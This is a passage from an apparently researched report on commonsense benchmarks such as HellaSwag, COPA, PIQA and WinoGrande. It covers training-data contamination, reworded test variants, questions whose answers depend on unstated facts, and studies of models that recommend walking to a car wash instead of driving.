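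Google's 2023 report on the Gemini models gives more direct evidence that exposure to the source texts raises scores. Google trained the models for a hundred extra steps on extracts from the websites behind HellaSwag's training set. Given one solved example, Gemini Ultra then scored 96.0% on the validation questions. Google's main published score for the model, with ten examples and without the extra training, was 87.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the number of examples differs, but more examples would normally help, so training on the extracts probably added at least eight points. Google concluded that HellaSwag scores are sensitive to what is in the training data.

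It is hard to know how often ordinary training data includes these texts. *FLUX* (2026), a study of how to select training text, searched about 62 million documents and found 73 that overlapped with HellaSwag, affecting 82 questions. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) searched samples of four large text collections for any 13-word sequence from a HellaSwag question. They found matches for 0.02% to 0.29% of the questions.

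Those low percentages are poor evidence that a model was not trained on the articles, because each sample had at most a million documents. The sample from C4, one of the four collections, matched 0.12% of HellaSwag's questions. C4 has about 365 million documents, so the full collection could match as many as 44% if every matching text appeared only once. The real share is likely to be lower because popular passages appear on many pages.

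### Word overlap

Training text can also help without containing any of the benchmark. Kim and colleagues tested whether models do better on a benchmark when their training text uses words in similar proportions. They measured this with a quantity called unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the benchmark's words, P(w) is its share of the training text, and the sum runs over every word in the benchmark. If "dog" makes up 1% of a benchmark, it adds 0.08 bits to the total when it makes up 0.5% of the training text, and 0.10 bits when it makes up only 0.1%. A lower total means the benchmark and the training text match more closely.

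Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch, changing the text collection but not the training method. Models trained on C4 scored higher on HellaSwag and PIQA than models trained on two newer collections that researchers generally consider higher in quality. C4's vocabulary was also the closest to that of both benchmarks.

Other differences between the collections could have caused this, so the team ran a second experiment within a single collection. They ranked its documents by how well their vocabulary matched seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the top 20%. It averaged about four points higher on those seven benchmarks than a model trained on random documents, while the two models' averages on four other benchmarks differed much less. Most of the gain remained after the team removed documents that shared long passages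 with the benchmarks, so leaked questions weren't the main cause.

This is good evidence that a HellaSwag score partly reflects the choice of training text. But the effect is a few points in small models under log-likelihood scoring, far too small to explain the rise from 47% to 95%.

### The arithmetic of saturation

When a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 98% on COPA's 500 test questions, this is 0.63 percentage points. At 95% on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, it is 0.22 points.

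COPA is therefore too small to rank the best models. Suppose one model makes 8 mistakes (98.4%) and another makes 12 (97.6%), and 4 of the mistakes are on the same questions. The models then differ on 12 questions, and the first model gets 8 of them right. Twelve flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. ST-MoE's lead over DeBERTa is also four questions.

HellaSwag has enough questions to detect a difference of half a point, but its faulty labels make a difference that small hard to interpret. By the lower estimates of these faults, a model that always chose a sensible ending would score about 96%, because some questions have equally good endings, and wrong labels would lower its score by another point. GPT-4 was thus around the level where better common sense stops improving the score. A model could still score higher by learning which of two good endings the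 benchmark counts as correct. Gemini Ultra's 96.0% after training on the source texts may be an example, although the ceiling is too uncertain to be sure.

### Why researchers still use these tests

HellaSwag still separates small models. In the *Gaperon* comparison, models with 1.2 to 2 billion parameters had zero-shot scores from 52% to 73%. *FLUX* used it for models with 530 million to 3 billion parameters, and *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) includes both HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

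Researchers also use these benchmarks to compare training data, as Kim and colleagues did. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande among its core tests. Log-likelihood scoring suits this work because it takes little compute and doesn't require a model to follow instructions. It also produces scores further below the ceiling. In the *Gaperon* report, other developers' models with 22 to 32 billion parameters scored between 80% and 87% this way, even with five solved examples.

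Given the word-overlap result, a team that chooses its training text by HellaSwag scores may partly be choosing text that resembles video captions and wikiHow articles.

### Rewording HellaSwag

If a model has the knowledge that a question tests, it should still succeed when the question takes a different form. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HellaSwag-Pro* with seven kinds of variant. They produced 11,200 variants from 1,600 questions, half from HellaSwag and half from a Chinese counterpart they had built. Alibaba's model Qwen-Max wrote the drafts, and people then checked them and threw out more than half.

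| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| Problem restatement | New wording for the context and the correct option |
| Reverse conversion | The model gets the outcome and picks the context |
| Causal inference | The model picks the reason for what happened |
| Sentence ordering | The model puts shuffled sentences in order |
| Scenario refinement | A small change to the context makes a different option correct |
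| Negative transformation | The model picks what will *not* happen |
| Critical testing | A changed context makes "none of the above" correct |

Li and colleagues tested 41 models, and every one did worse on the variants than on the original questions. People did about equally well on both.

| | English, original | English, variants | Chinese, original | Chinese, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
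| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 70.2% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1% | 66.0% | 95.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8% | 60.7% | 90.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 87.6% | 62.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.0% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.5% | 41.3% | 65.8% | 48.6% |

Restatement caused almost no trouble. Negative transformation was by far the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9%. Qwen-Max did best on the Chinese variants, but it had an advantage because it had helped write them.

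*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested some newer models in a similar way, using a small model trained to write the same seven kinds of variant. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 66.2% on the original questions to 34.4% on the new variants, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 71.5% to 35.7%. The strongest models in *HellaSwag-Pro* date from 2024, and none of the 41 was a reasoning model, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

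### Rewording WinoGrande

*WinoWhat* makes a narrower change, rewording WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the blank comes at the end. Five language models suggested rewordings, and the researchers chose the best for each sentence, correcting 433 by hand. They also dropped 82 sentences that broke the rules of the original puzzles. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 rewordings, and all three accepted 85.

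| Model | WinoGrande | WinoWhat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% |

All the models did worse, most by 6 to 12 points. Gevers and Daelemans later ran *WinoWhat* on 23 models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. It was the only one of their four revised benchmarks that substantially changed the models' ranking.

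The rewording also changes what the evaluator scores. In the original format, the evaluator scores the words after the blank, which are the same for both names. If the sentence about Robert and Samuel getting ready for school ends "the one with less time was", the evaluator scores the names. A model might then prefer "Robert" because it is the more common name, a bias the original method largely avoids. The researchers consider the new method a better measure of whether a model understands the sentence, and suggest that it may explain the drop.

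### Memorized wording or confusing variants

One explanation for these drops is that models have memorized the wording of the originals. *WinoWhat* tested this with models whose training data is public. It found none of the WinoGrande validation sentences in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, yet Pythia 12B still lost 11 points. The training data of the first Llama models contained 22 of the sentences, but the models did not do significantly better on those. *WinoWhat* also labeled and reworded 100 sentences from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public, and most models did worse on the reworded versions of these too.

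The *HellaSwag-Pro* results also count against memorization as the main cause. A model that had memorized HellaSwag's wording should struggle when that wording changes, but restatement was one of the easiest variants. Qwen-Max's fluent rewriting may have hidden some of the drop in accuracy by making the correct option stand out from the old wrong ones. *Gaperon* shows that severe memorization can make scores fragile. They collapsed after slight changes to the prompt format when benchmark data made up more than 75% of the training mix.

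Wording still affects scores to some extent. Ruzzetti (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, found that models generally do better on tests whose words overlap with their training data, and that replacing words can lower their scores even when the meaning stays the same. Familiarity with common phrases could explain this, even if the models haven't memorized particular questions.

The variants cause some of the drop. In one *HellaSwag-Pro* question, a woman bends down and grabs a barbell. The negative version ends "The lady will not", and the correct option is "swings and lands in her arms". Two wrong options begin with "bend" and "adjust", which are grammatical after "will not", while "swings" isn't. Li and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood, so the grammar favors those wrong options. An average of 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, suggests that something steered the models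 toward wrong answers, though they may also have ignored the "not".

The same question's scenario refinement has a doubtful label. In it, the woman changes her mind, and the ending labelled correct for "instead of lifting the barbell, she" is again "swings and lands in her arms". Pulling the barbell forward seems at least as sensible. But labels this bad can't be very common, because people scored 96% on the English variants.

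Log-likelihood scoring also works poorly for variants whose answers are "none of the above" or a sequence of numbers. When the open models saw three solved examples and wrote out their reasoning in English, their average on the variants rose from 45% to 65%. Much of their apparent weakness therefore came from how they had to answer.

That does not explain GPT-4o's drop of 18 points in English, since it wrote its answers from the start. The most likely reason is that several variants are harder for models, though not for people. Choosing what will not happen takes an extra step, and a model can continue a story well without being good at this step. Paraphrasing the questions while keeping the task, grammar and scoring method the same would be a cleaner test of memorized wording.

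## Why the questions do not require knowledge of the current state of the world

The labels in HellaSwag and COPA do not depend on what happens in the world. Correcting the grammar, resolving disputed labels and rewriting options that hint at the answer would not change this. COPA's answer key dates from 2011, and a model trained only on text from that year or earlier could get full marks on it today.

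Many everyday questions don't work like this. "Is the pharmacy on the corner open?" has one right answer at noon and usually another at midnight, although the wording is the same. It is a state-dependent question, meaning that the correct answer changes when the world state changes. If q is the wording and s is the world state, the label is a function of both:

y(q, s)

To answer reliably, a model needs the wording and some way of learning s. COPA and HellaSwag store a single label for each question, which makes the label a function of the wording alone:

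y(q)

COPA's scoring program compares a system's choices with a stored list of what Gordon and colleagues call "gold-standard answers". In HellaSwag, the correct answer is the ending that came next in the original caption or article. Neither dataset records the state of the world for its questions, so a researcher can't ask the same question under two different states and check that the model's answer changes.

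Gordon and colleagues describe a COPA premise as "a hypothetical state of the world", so a model could not look it up. The man who broke his toe in one premise doesn't exist, so no search engine or camera could reveal whether he was holding a hammer. Access to current news would not help a model on the test, except perhaps by adding to its general knowledge.

### The neighbor's door

A sample question on Gordon's COPA page has the premise "I knocked on my neighbor's door." The possible results are "My neighbor invited me in" and "My neighbor left his house", and the first is clearly the intended answer. For that to happen, the neighbor has to be at home, hear the knock and want a visitor. None of this is in the premise, but readers assume it because it is often true when somebody knocks on a door.

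If the neighbor has been on holiday since Saturday, he can't invite anyone in or leave his house, so neither option fits. The right answer is that nobody came to the door, which isn't on the list. The wording of the question is the same as before, and someone who knew the neighbor was away would get no credit for it on COPA.

*Toward a Useful Concept of Causality for Lexical Semantics* (Hobbs, 2005) explains why people leave out most of the conditions behind an event when they describe its cause. Flipping a switch turns on a light only if the wiring is intact, the bulb works and the power plant is running. Hobbs calls the whole set of events and conditions behind an effect its causal complex. Most of them are "presumable", meaning roughly that people can take them for granted unless they have evidence to the contrary. In ordinary speech, people use the word "cause" only for the few they can't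 take for granted. To drive a car, for example, somebody has to fill the tank and turn the key, but people usually mention only the key. If the tank is empty, they can no longer take the fuel for granted. In COPA, the background conditions behind the labeled option are always in place unless the premise rules them out.

Conclusions like the one about the neighbor are defeasible, meaning that a person can reasonably draw them and later have to withdraw them. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. They are probably having a work meeting, but this is much less likely if they are toddlers. *DERELAB* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning by revealing facts one at a time over a conversation. A good reasoner should change its conclusion when a new fact matters and keep it when the fact is irrelevant. Gordon and colleagues wrote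 that COPA is about defeasible inferences, but its questions only ask for the initial conclusion and never add a fact that could overturn it.

*Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (Cui, Milikic and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that pairs causes and effects with "supporters", facts that strengthen the causal link, and "defeaters", facts that weaken it. In one example, an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline. The supporter is that rebuilding takes a lot of money, and the defeater is that neighboring countries send enough help months later.

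Cui and colleagues used the dataset to test formulas for the strength of a causal link. One of these, CEQ, relies on how often words occur together, as the early COPA systems did. It correctly raised its score for 83.1% of the supporters but lowered it for only 17.5% of the defeaters, probably because a defeater is on the same topic as the cause and effect and so adds related words even though it weakens the causal link. A formula trained for the purpose handled 75.8% of the defeaters correctly. Recognizing a typical cause is therefore a different skill from noticing that something has interfered with it, and COPA tests only the first.

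Cui and colleagues asked their annotators for effects that came months, years or even centuries after the cause, because it is hard to think of defeaters over short intervals. Most COPA results follow within seconds or minutes, which may be part of why a single fixed label seems natural for them, although surprises can still happen in that time, as with the neighbor's holiday.

### Averaging over typical states

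Someone who doesn't know the state can still choose sensibly by considering what it usually is. Let P(s | q) be the probability of the state s given the wording of the question, and let P(option | q, s) be the probability of the option in that state. The overall plausibility of an option is an average over all the possible states, weighted by how likely each one is:

plausibility(option) = Σₛ P(s | q) × P(option | q, s)

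The labels mostly match what people find plausible, so the way to score well is to choose the option for which this sum is highest.

The sum equals P(option | q) by a basic rule of probability, and this expression does not include the state. A model can therefore learn this quantity directly. Stories contain many people who knock on a door and then go inside, so a model trained to predict text can learn that an invitation is a likely continuation without representing where the neighbor is. Log-likelihood scoring measures a very similar quantity, the probability of the option's words after the context. The two differ because people write about surprising events disproportionately often and leave out routine ones.

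Hobbs's account gives a special case of the formula. If s includes every relevant condition, the effect either happens or doesn't, so P(option | q, s) is always 1 or 0. The sum is then the probability that all the remaining conditions hold. Suppose a light needs four things besides the flip of a switch, and each is in order 99% of the time, independently of the others. The light comes on with a probability of 0.99⁴, or about 96%. That is high enough to choose "The light came on" as the more plausible result, but it doesn't help identify which of the four has failed when the light stays off.

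### A tap and a closed valve

In an invented question in COPA's format, Omar turns on the kitchen tap, and the possible results are that water runs into the sink or that nothing comes out. The relevant state of the world is whether the mains valve, which lets water into the house, is open. Suppose the probabilities are as follows, with a small chance of water when the valve is closed because some may be left in the pipes.

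| Mains valve | Probability of this state | Water runs | Nothing comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Closed | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The plausibility of each option is

water runs: 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.971

nothing comes out: 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.029

Given only the premise, the first option is correct, and a benchmark would label it that way. But if a plumber closed the valve an hour ago, only the second row of the table applies. The correct answer to the same question is then "nothing comes out", which is 19 times as likely as running water.

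A model doesn't even need a good estimate of how often valves are open. If p is the probability that the valve is open, water is the better answer whenever

0.99p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.5

which is true for any p above about 0.48. A model that believed half of all valves to be closed would still choose the running water. It would get the same mark as a model with the correct figure of 98%, or as one that had never come across mains valves and had simply read about a lot of taps.

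The example also shows how much knowing the state can improve predictions. Someone who always predicts water is right in 97.1% of kitchens, while someone who checks the valve first is right in 98.9%. The difference is less than two points because it comes entirely from the 2% of kitchens where the valve is closed. In those kitchens, the person who checks is right 95% of the time and the other person only 5%.

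People are also more likely to ask about a tap when something is wrong with it. If the valve were closed in 40% of the homes where somebody asked, always predicting that water will flow would be right 61% of the time and checking the valve first 97%, although both approaches answer the benchmark question correctly.

*BrainBench* (2026) found that language models did worst in categories where the answer that fits most similar-sounding situations is wrong in the particular case. For example, walking is usually a sensible way to get somewhere nearby, but not to a car wash, because the car has to be there to be washed.

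### Reading, stable facts and changeable facts

A question about an everyday situation can make three different demands on a model.

| Demand | Example | Can the answer change while the wording stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the context | Whether a woman hummed or trembled | No |
| Knowing stable facts | A trash bag is flexible and a tin can is not | No |
| Using changeable facts | Whether the neighbor is at home | Yes |

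PIQA is mostly about stable facts, such as the properties of materials. In one of Bisk and colleagues' examples, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the choice is between blowing into a tin can and blowing into a trash bag. In another, the goal is to find something lost on a carpet by putting either a solid seal or a hair net over the end of a vacuum cleaner. The hair net is right because it lets air through and catches the object. Someone following this advice would need to know whether they had a hair net and a working vacuum cleaner, but answering the question doesn't require knowing either.

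Another PIQA goal is to make sure that all the clocks in a house are accurate. The better solution is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones and check them once a year. Answering correctly doesn't require knowing the time. The example of temporal common sense in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* is that an egg cooks faster than a cake bakes, which doesn't depend on the date.

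When Bisk and colleagues reviewed models' errors on PIQA, they found that some answers marked wrong were correct, but they had to search the web to confirm this. They were presumably looking up obscure know-how that would have been just as true a year earlier.

Balanced COPA makes a model use the premise without requiring it to know any facts that change over time. In one original question, a woman hums to herself, and the possible causes are that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous. In the mirrored version by Kavumba and colleagues, the woman trembles, so nervousness becomes the correct answer. Both versions have the same options, so a model that ignores the premise can get only one version right.

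However, the answer changes only because the wording changes. The two versions are separate questions, each with one fixed label, y(q₁) and y(q₂), and answering them doesn't require finding out anything about the woman. Getting both right doesn't show that a model knows much about stable facts either, since it could do so by associating trembling with nerves. To test the use of changeable facts, a researcher would have to keep the premise and options the same and change the situation from s₁ to s₂, so that the correct answers y(q, s₁) and y(q, s₂) were different.

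A written test can vary the state of the world by mentioning it in the context, as Li and colleagues did in some of their *HellaSwag-Pro* variants. In one, a woman who has grabbed a barbell realizes that she forgot her weightlifting gloves and postpones her workout. None of the four original endings fits any more, so the correct answer is a fifth option that rejects them all.

This variant is an improvement because the model has to give up the usual ending. But the context mentions the gloves, so the model only has to read about them, whereas a friend waiting at the gym would have to realize that something might have come up and then call her. The variant tests whether a model can use a fact it is given, but does not test whether it would detect that the fact was missing.

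Even with the facts supplied, success on an original question was a poor guide to success on its variants. Li and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o got 71% of the variants right when it had answered the original English question correctly, and 63% when it hadn't. These percentages cover all seven kinds of variant, including some that change only the form of the question, so they don't isolate the effect of a changed situation.

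### Whether the questions require a model of the scene

Zellers and colleagues might disagree with some of this, because they thought people answer HellaSwag questions by modeling world states, such as the dog being dry before its bath.

People may well answer HellaSwag questions by picturing the scene. For example, a reader might infer that a dog is dry from the words of the context and general knowledge about dogs and baths. The state of the scene is then a function of the question's wording, s = f(q), so the label y(q, f(q)) still depends only on q. The reader needs no other facts to picture the scene. Even if HellaSwag involves scene states, at least for people, that gives no reason to think it involves the present state of the world.

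It doesn't show that models need scene states either. Zellers and colleagues wrote that a model might answer some of the questions without reasoning deeply if it saw an enormous number of examples, and that future models might succeed only by picking up on "spurious patterns".

One of HellaSwag's sample questions shows how little the state of a scene can matter. A man puts lubricant on a stone, takes a knife and explains how to sharpen it. In the right ending, he stops sharpening and cuts slivers of paper to show how sharp the knife is. A reader who pictures the scene has to suppose that the sharpening worked, which the context doesn't mention. But in the other endings, the man uses the knife to smooth the stone, removes a previously unmentioned appliance, or cuts "the bottom" and places a tube in a corner. The ending with the paper would be the best of the four even if the knife were still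 blunt, so a model can choose it without knowing whether the knife is sharp.

A more modest objection is that following even a short scene requires keeping track of what changes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) gives the example of a key taken out of a box. If the box held only the key, a reader knows that it is now empty, even though the text never states this. Some benchmark questions surely depend on inferences like this. But HellaSwag's contexts are only a few sentences long, so there isn't much to track, and many of its questions can be answered without the context. The overall score combines these questions with any that depend on a change in the scene, so it can't show how well a model handles the second kind.

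Models may also keep track of a scene when the test doesn't require it. Drożdż and Heilbron tested this with short stories in which characters move objects from place to place. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the correct final location and to a wrong one, and had 48 people read the same kind of story and choose between locations. People chose correctly 79.3% of the time. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no mistakes. The results were similar when the objects had made-up names, so the models weren't just relying on where such things usually are.

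The comparison slightly favors the models, since people had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Still, it is good evidence that training on ordinary text can produce this ability, even in small models. A low opinion of HellaSwag is therefore no reason to think that models can't follow a scene. But Drożdż and Heilbron had to control where each object went, and ask about it, to show that models do.

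A correct answer about a scene doesn't show how the model arrived at it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which objects go into and out of seven boxes and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from CodeLlama-13B's internal activity just before it answered. If the model kept a running record of all the boxes, a probe should have been able to recover every object's location. For objects mentioned in the text, it succeeded less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Another kind of probe, which only had to tell whether an object was in the box being asked about, was right almost 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%.

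Tang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers the relevant pieces of text once it has the question, rather than updating a picture of the world as it reads. This often works, but when somebody in the text removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as an unlikely answer in general instead of removing it from that particular box. From this, the researchers predicted several kinds of mistake and confirmed that models made them.

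In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in navigation, games and logic puzzles, which have definite states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories lead to the same state in such a system exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, a model with a coherent map should allow the same next turns after either one. Vafa and colleagues built their tests on this principle. They found that models that did well on existing tests had much less coherent representations of their worlds than they had seemed to, and could fail when the task changed slightly.

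These results come from more demanding tasks than HellaSwag, in which a model must follow several changes and its answers can be checked against a known true state. If correct answers on those tasks don't show whether a model has a coherent picture of the situation, choosing the most sensible of four endings is even weaker evidence. Even a model that followed every story perfectly would not know the current state of the world, such as whether a real neighbor was at home.

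### Why the makers fixed the labels

This fits COPA's purpose. Gordon and colleagues wanted it to cover one part of commonsense reasoning, causes and effects, in a form that a program could grade. They knew that their premises left out details. After the sentence about a man who loses his balance on a ladder, they list questions a reader might have, such as how high up the man was and whether he was drunk. They didn't supply the answers because the task was only to choose the more plausible option.

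Fixed labels also have practical advantages. Two people can check them once and agree, and a team in 2022 can compare its COPA score with one from 2011. If the labels depended on the current state of the world, somebody would have to update them whenever a relevant fact changed, and two laboratories that ran the test a month apart might grade against different answers.

The questions never vary the current state of the world, so the scores are not evidence that a model knows it. Each situation in HellaSwag is a few sentences of text, although Zellers and colleagues call it a dataset for "physically situated" commonsense reasoning, which could suggest a model placed in real surroundings and aware of them. A score of 95% shows that a model usually prefers the ending that people find most sensible, with the help of whatever cues the options contain. It does not show that the model would check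 current facts before giving advice that depended on them.

The format doesn't let a model express this caution. COPA has no option for "it depends on whether he is at home", and a model scored by log-likelihood can't ask a question or look anything up. An assistant that would tell Omar to check the valve before calling a plumber gets the same score as one that would assume the water was on.

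## Questions that turn on an unstated fact: the car wash studies

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted four chatbots' replies to a question about washing his car. He had told them the car wash was 50 meters away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

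COPA and HellaSwag reward a model for choosing what usually happens. People usually walk rather than drive 50 meters, so a model that chooses the usual action gets the car wash question wrong. The answer depends on where the car is, which the question doesn't mention.

Four days later, Wunderlich published a larger trial, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five chose driving every time and 33 never did.

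Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons: the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Some came close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first try because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten later runs, it repeated this argument but chose walking every time.

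### The frame problem

The post soon reached the forum Hacker News, where people connected it with the frame problem, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, when researchers hoped to build machines that reasoned in formal logic. An action changes a few facts and leaves nearly everything else the same, but a program that relies on strict logic can't conclude that something stayed the same just because nobody mentioned a change. Listing everything that each action leaves unchanged would be impractical.

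People now also use the name for the broader difficulty of knowing which unstated facts matter to a decision. The car wash question involves both the original problem and the broader one. Walking moves the person but leaves the car at home, and a good answer depends on noticing this. The question also leaves out the car's color, the weather and the price of a wash, none of which changes the answer. People usually find the relevant fact without going through such a list. A language model doesn't work from a written list of facts either, so it doesn't face the problem in its original form, but it still has to give the right unstated fact enough weight.

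### Walking against driving at 14 distances

The most detailed study is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, which first appeared in March and now includes results from July. They took seven models whose probabilities anyone can read and made each one answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The score for a question x is

s(x) = log p(walk | x) − log p(drive | x)

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the score is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1.

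With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models gave walking a higher probability than driving in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, meaning walking was nine times as probable as driving, to 13.8, meaning it was about a million times as probable. The same six models did almost as badly when the errand was filling the tank or replacing a flat tire. Over all three errands, they got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

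Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they asked the same thing about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. For a model that lets the car's location decide, the car wash score should be below zero at every distance, however the coffee score behaves. If the location is only one consideration among others, the two curves should have the same shape, with a roughly constant gap δ between them:

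s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The results look much more like the second case.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average gap δ | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
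| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The models seem to have learned a rule like "walk if it's close", which weakens gradually as the distance grows. Wanting to wash the car lowers the score for walking, and the answer depends on whether it does so enough to cancel the rule. For Qwen3-32B at 10 meters, the formula predicts a score of 8.4 − 2.9 = 5.5, and the measured score was 4.9. The errand affected the model, but far too little to change its answer.

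GPT-OSS-120B got the question right even though the errand changed its score less than it changed Qwen3-32B's, because it had only slightly preferred walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. Other tests also suggest that its success was fragile. In Wunderlich's trial, which required a reason and set the distance at 50 meters, it chose driving in one of ten tries.

The six models' car wash scores start well above zero, which is stronger evidence against them than the similar shapes of the two curves. The correlation between the curves was at least 0.80 for every model and errand, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be strongly correlated. A sensible adviser might also become surer about driving as the distance grew, since a long walk is a second reason to drive.

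Models do handle some unstated requirements correctly. When the errand was to bring home a heavy purchase, four of six models chose to drive at every distance from 50 meters to 50 kilometers.

### Removing the requirement

A model can also choose driving without taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash. It might default to driving as the safer recommendation. To test for this, an experimenter can change the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the better answer, and check whether the model switches its answer.

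Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. The two versions differ by a word or two. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can take by hand. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version, and the edit had to reverse their preference. Let p_A be the share of answers that respect the requirement when it applies, and p_R the share that still do so after the edit has removed it. The paired score is

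(p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2

A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The table also shows accuracy on the 16 "presence" scenarios, in which something has to be at the destination, as the car does in the car wash question.

| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Paired score | Presence scenarios, requirement applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
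| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 92% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 86% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 75% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 71% | 28% |
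| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93% | – |

Every model made more mistakes when the requirement was gone than when it applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied requirements that no longer existed in about 18% of its answers. It would have ranked first on a test with only car wash questions, but it ranks fourth on the paired score. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same raters' answers were also used to choose which scenarios to keep.

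Presence scenarios were the hardest. The ten models averaged 73% accuracy on them, compared with 92% or more on scenarios about other requirements, such as having the right tool or arriving during opening hours. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Results were similar for an earlier set of 500 prompts by the same team, which 14 models answered in their own words. Accuracy was 62% on presence questions and 82% to 93% on the others.

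The paired questions also revealed a mistake in automated grading. When its instructions included the original requirement, a grading model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong.

### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this kind of failure salience bias. In their account, a model gives too much weight to details in the question, especially numbers, and too little to unstated conditions. The car wash is their opening example, and their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests involving plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 meters under the sea or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes figures that encourage the model to calculate. The correct response is to explain why the plan is impossible instead of doing the calculation.

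Experts wrote the first examples, and a language model produced more in the same style. Other models checked that each request was impossible, sounded natural and had no harmless part that a model could answer separately. A strong model then tried to answer the request. If its answer identified the problem, the program rewrote the request to hide the problem better. The benchmark included only requests that the strong model failed on, and Wu and colleagues kept up to five versions of each.

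| Model | Avoided the trap | Went ahead without objecting | Noticed the problem and went ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 41.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% | 22.9% |
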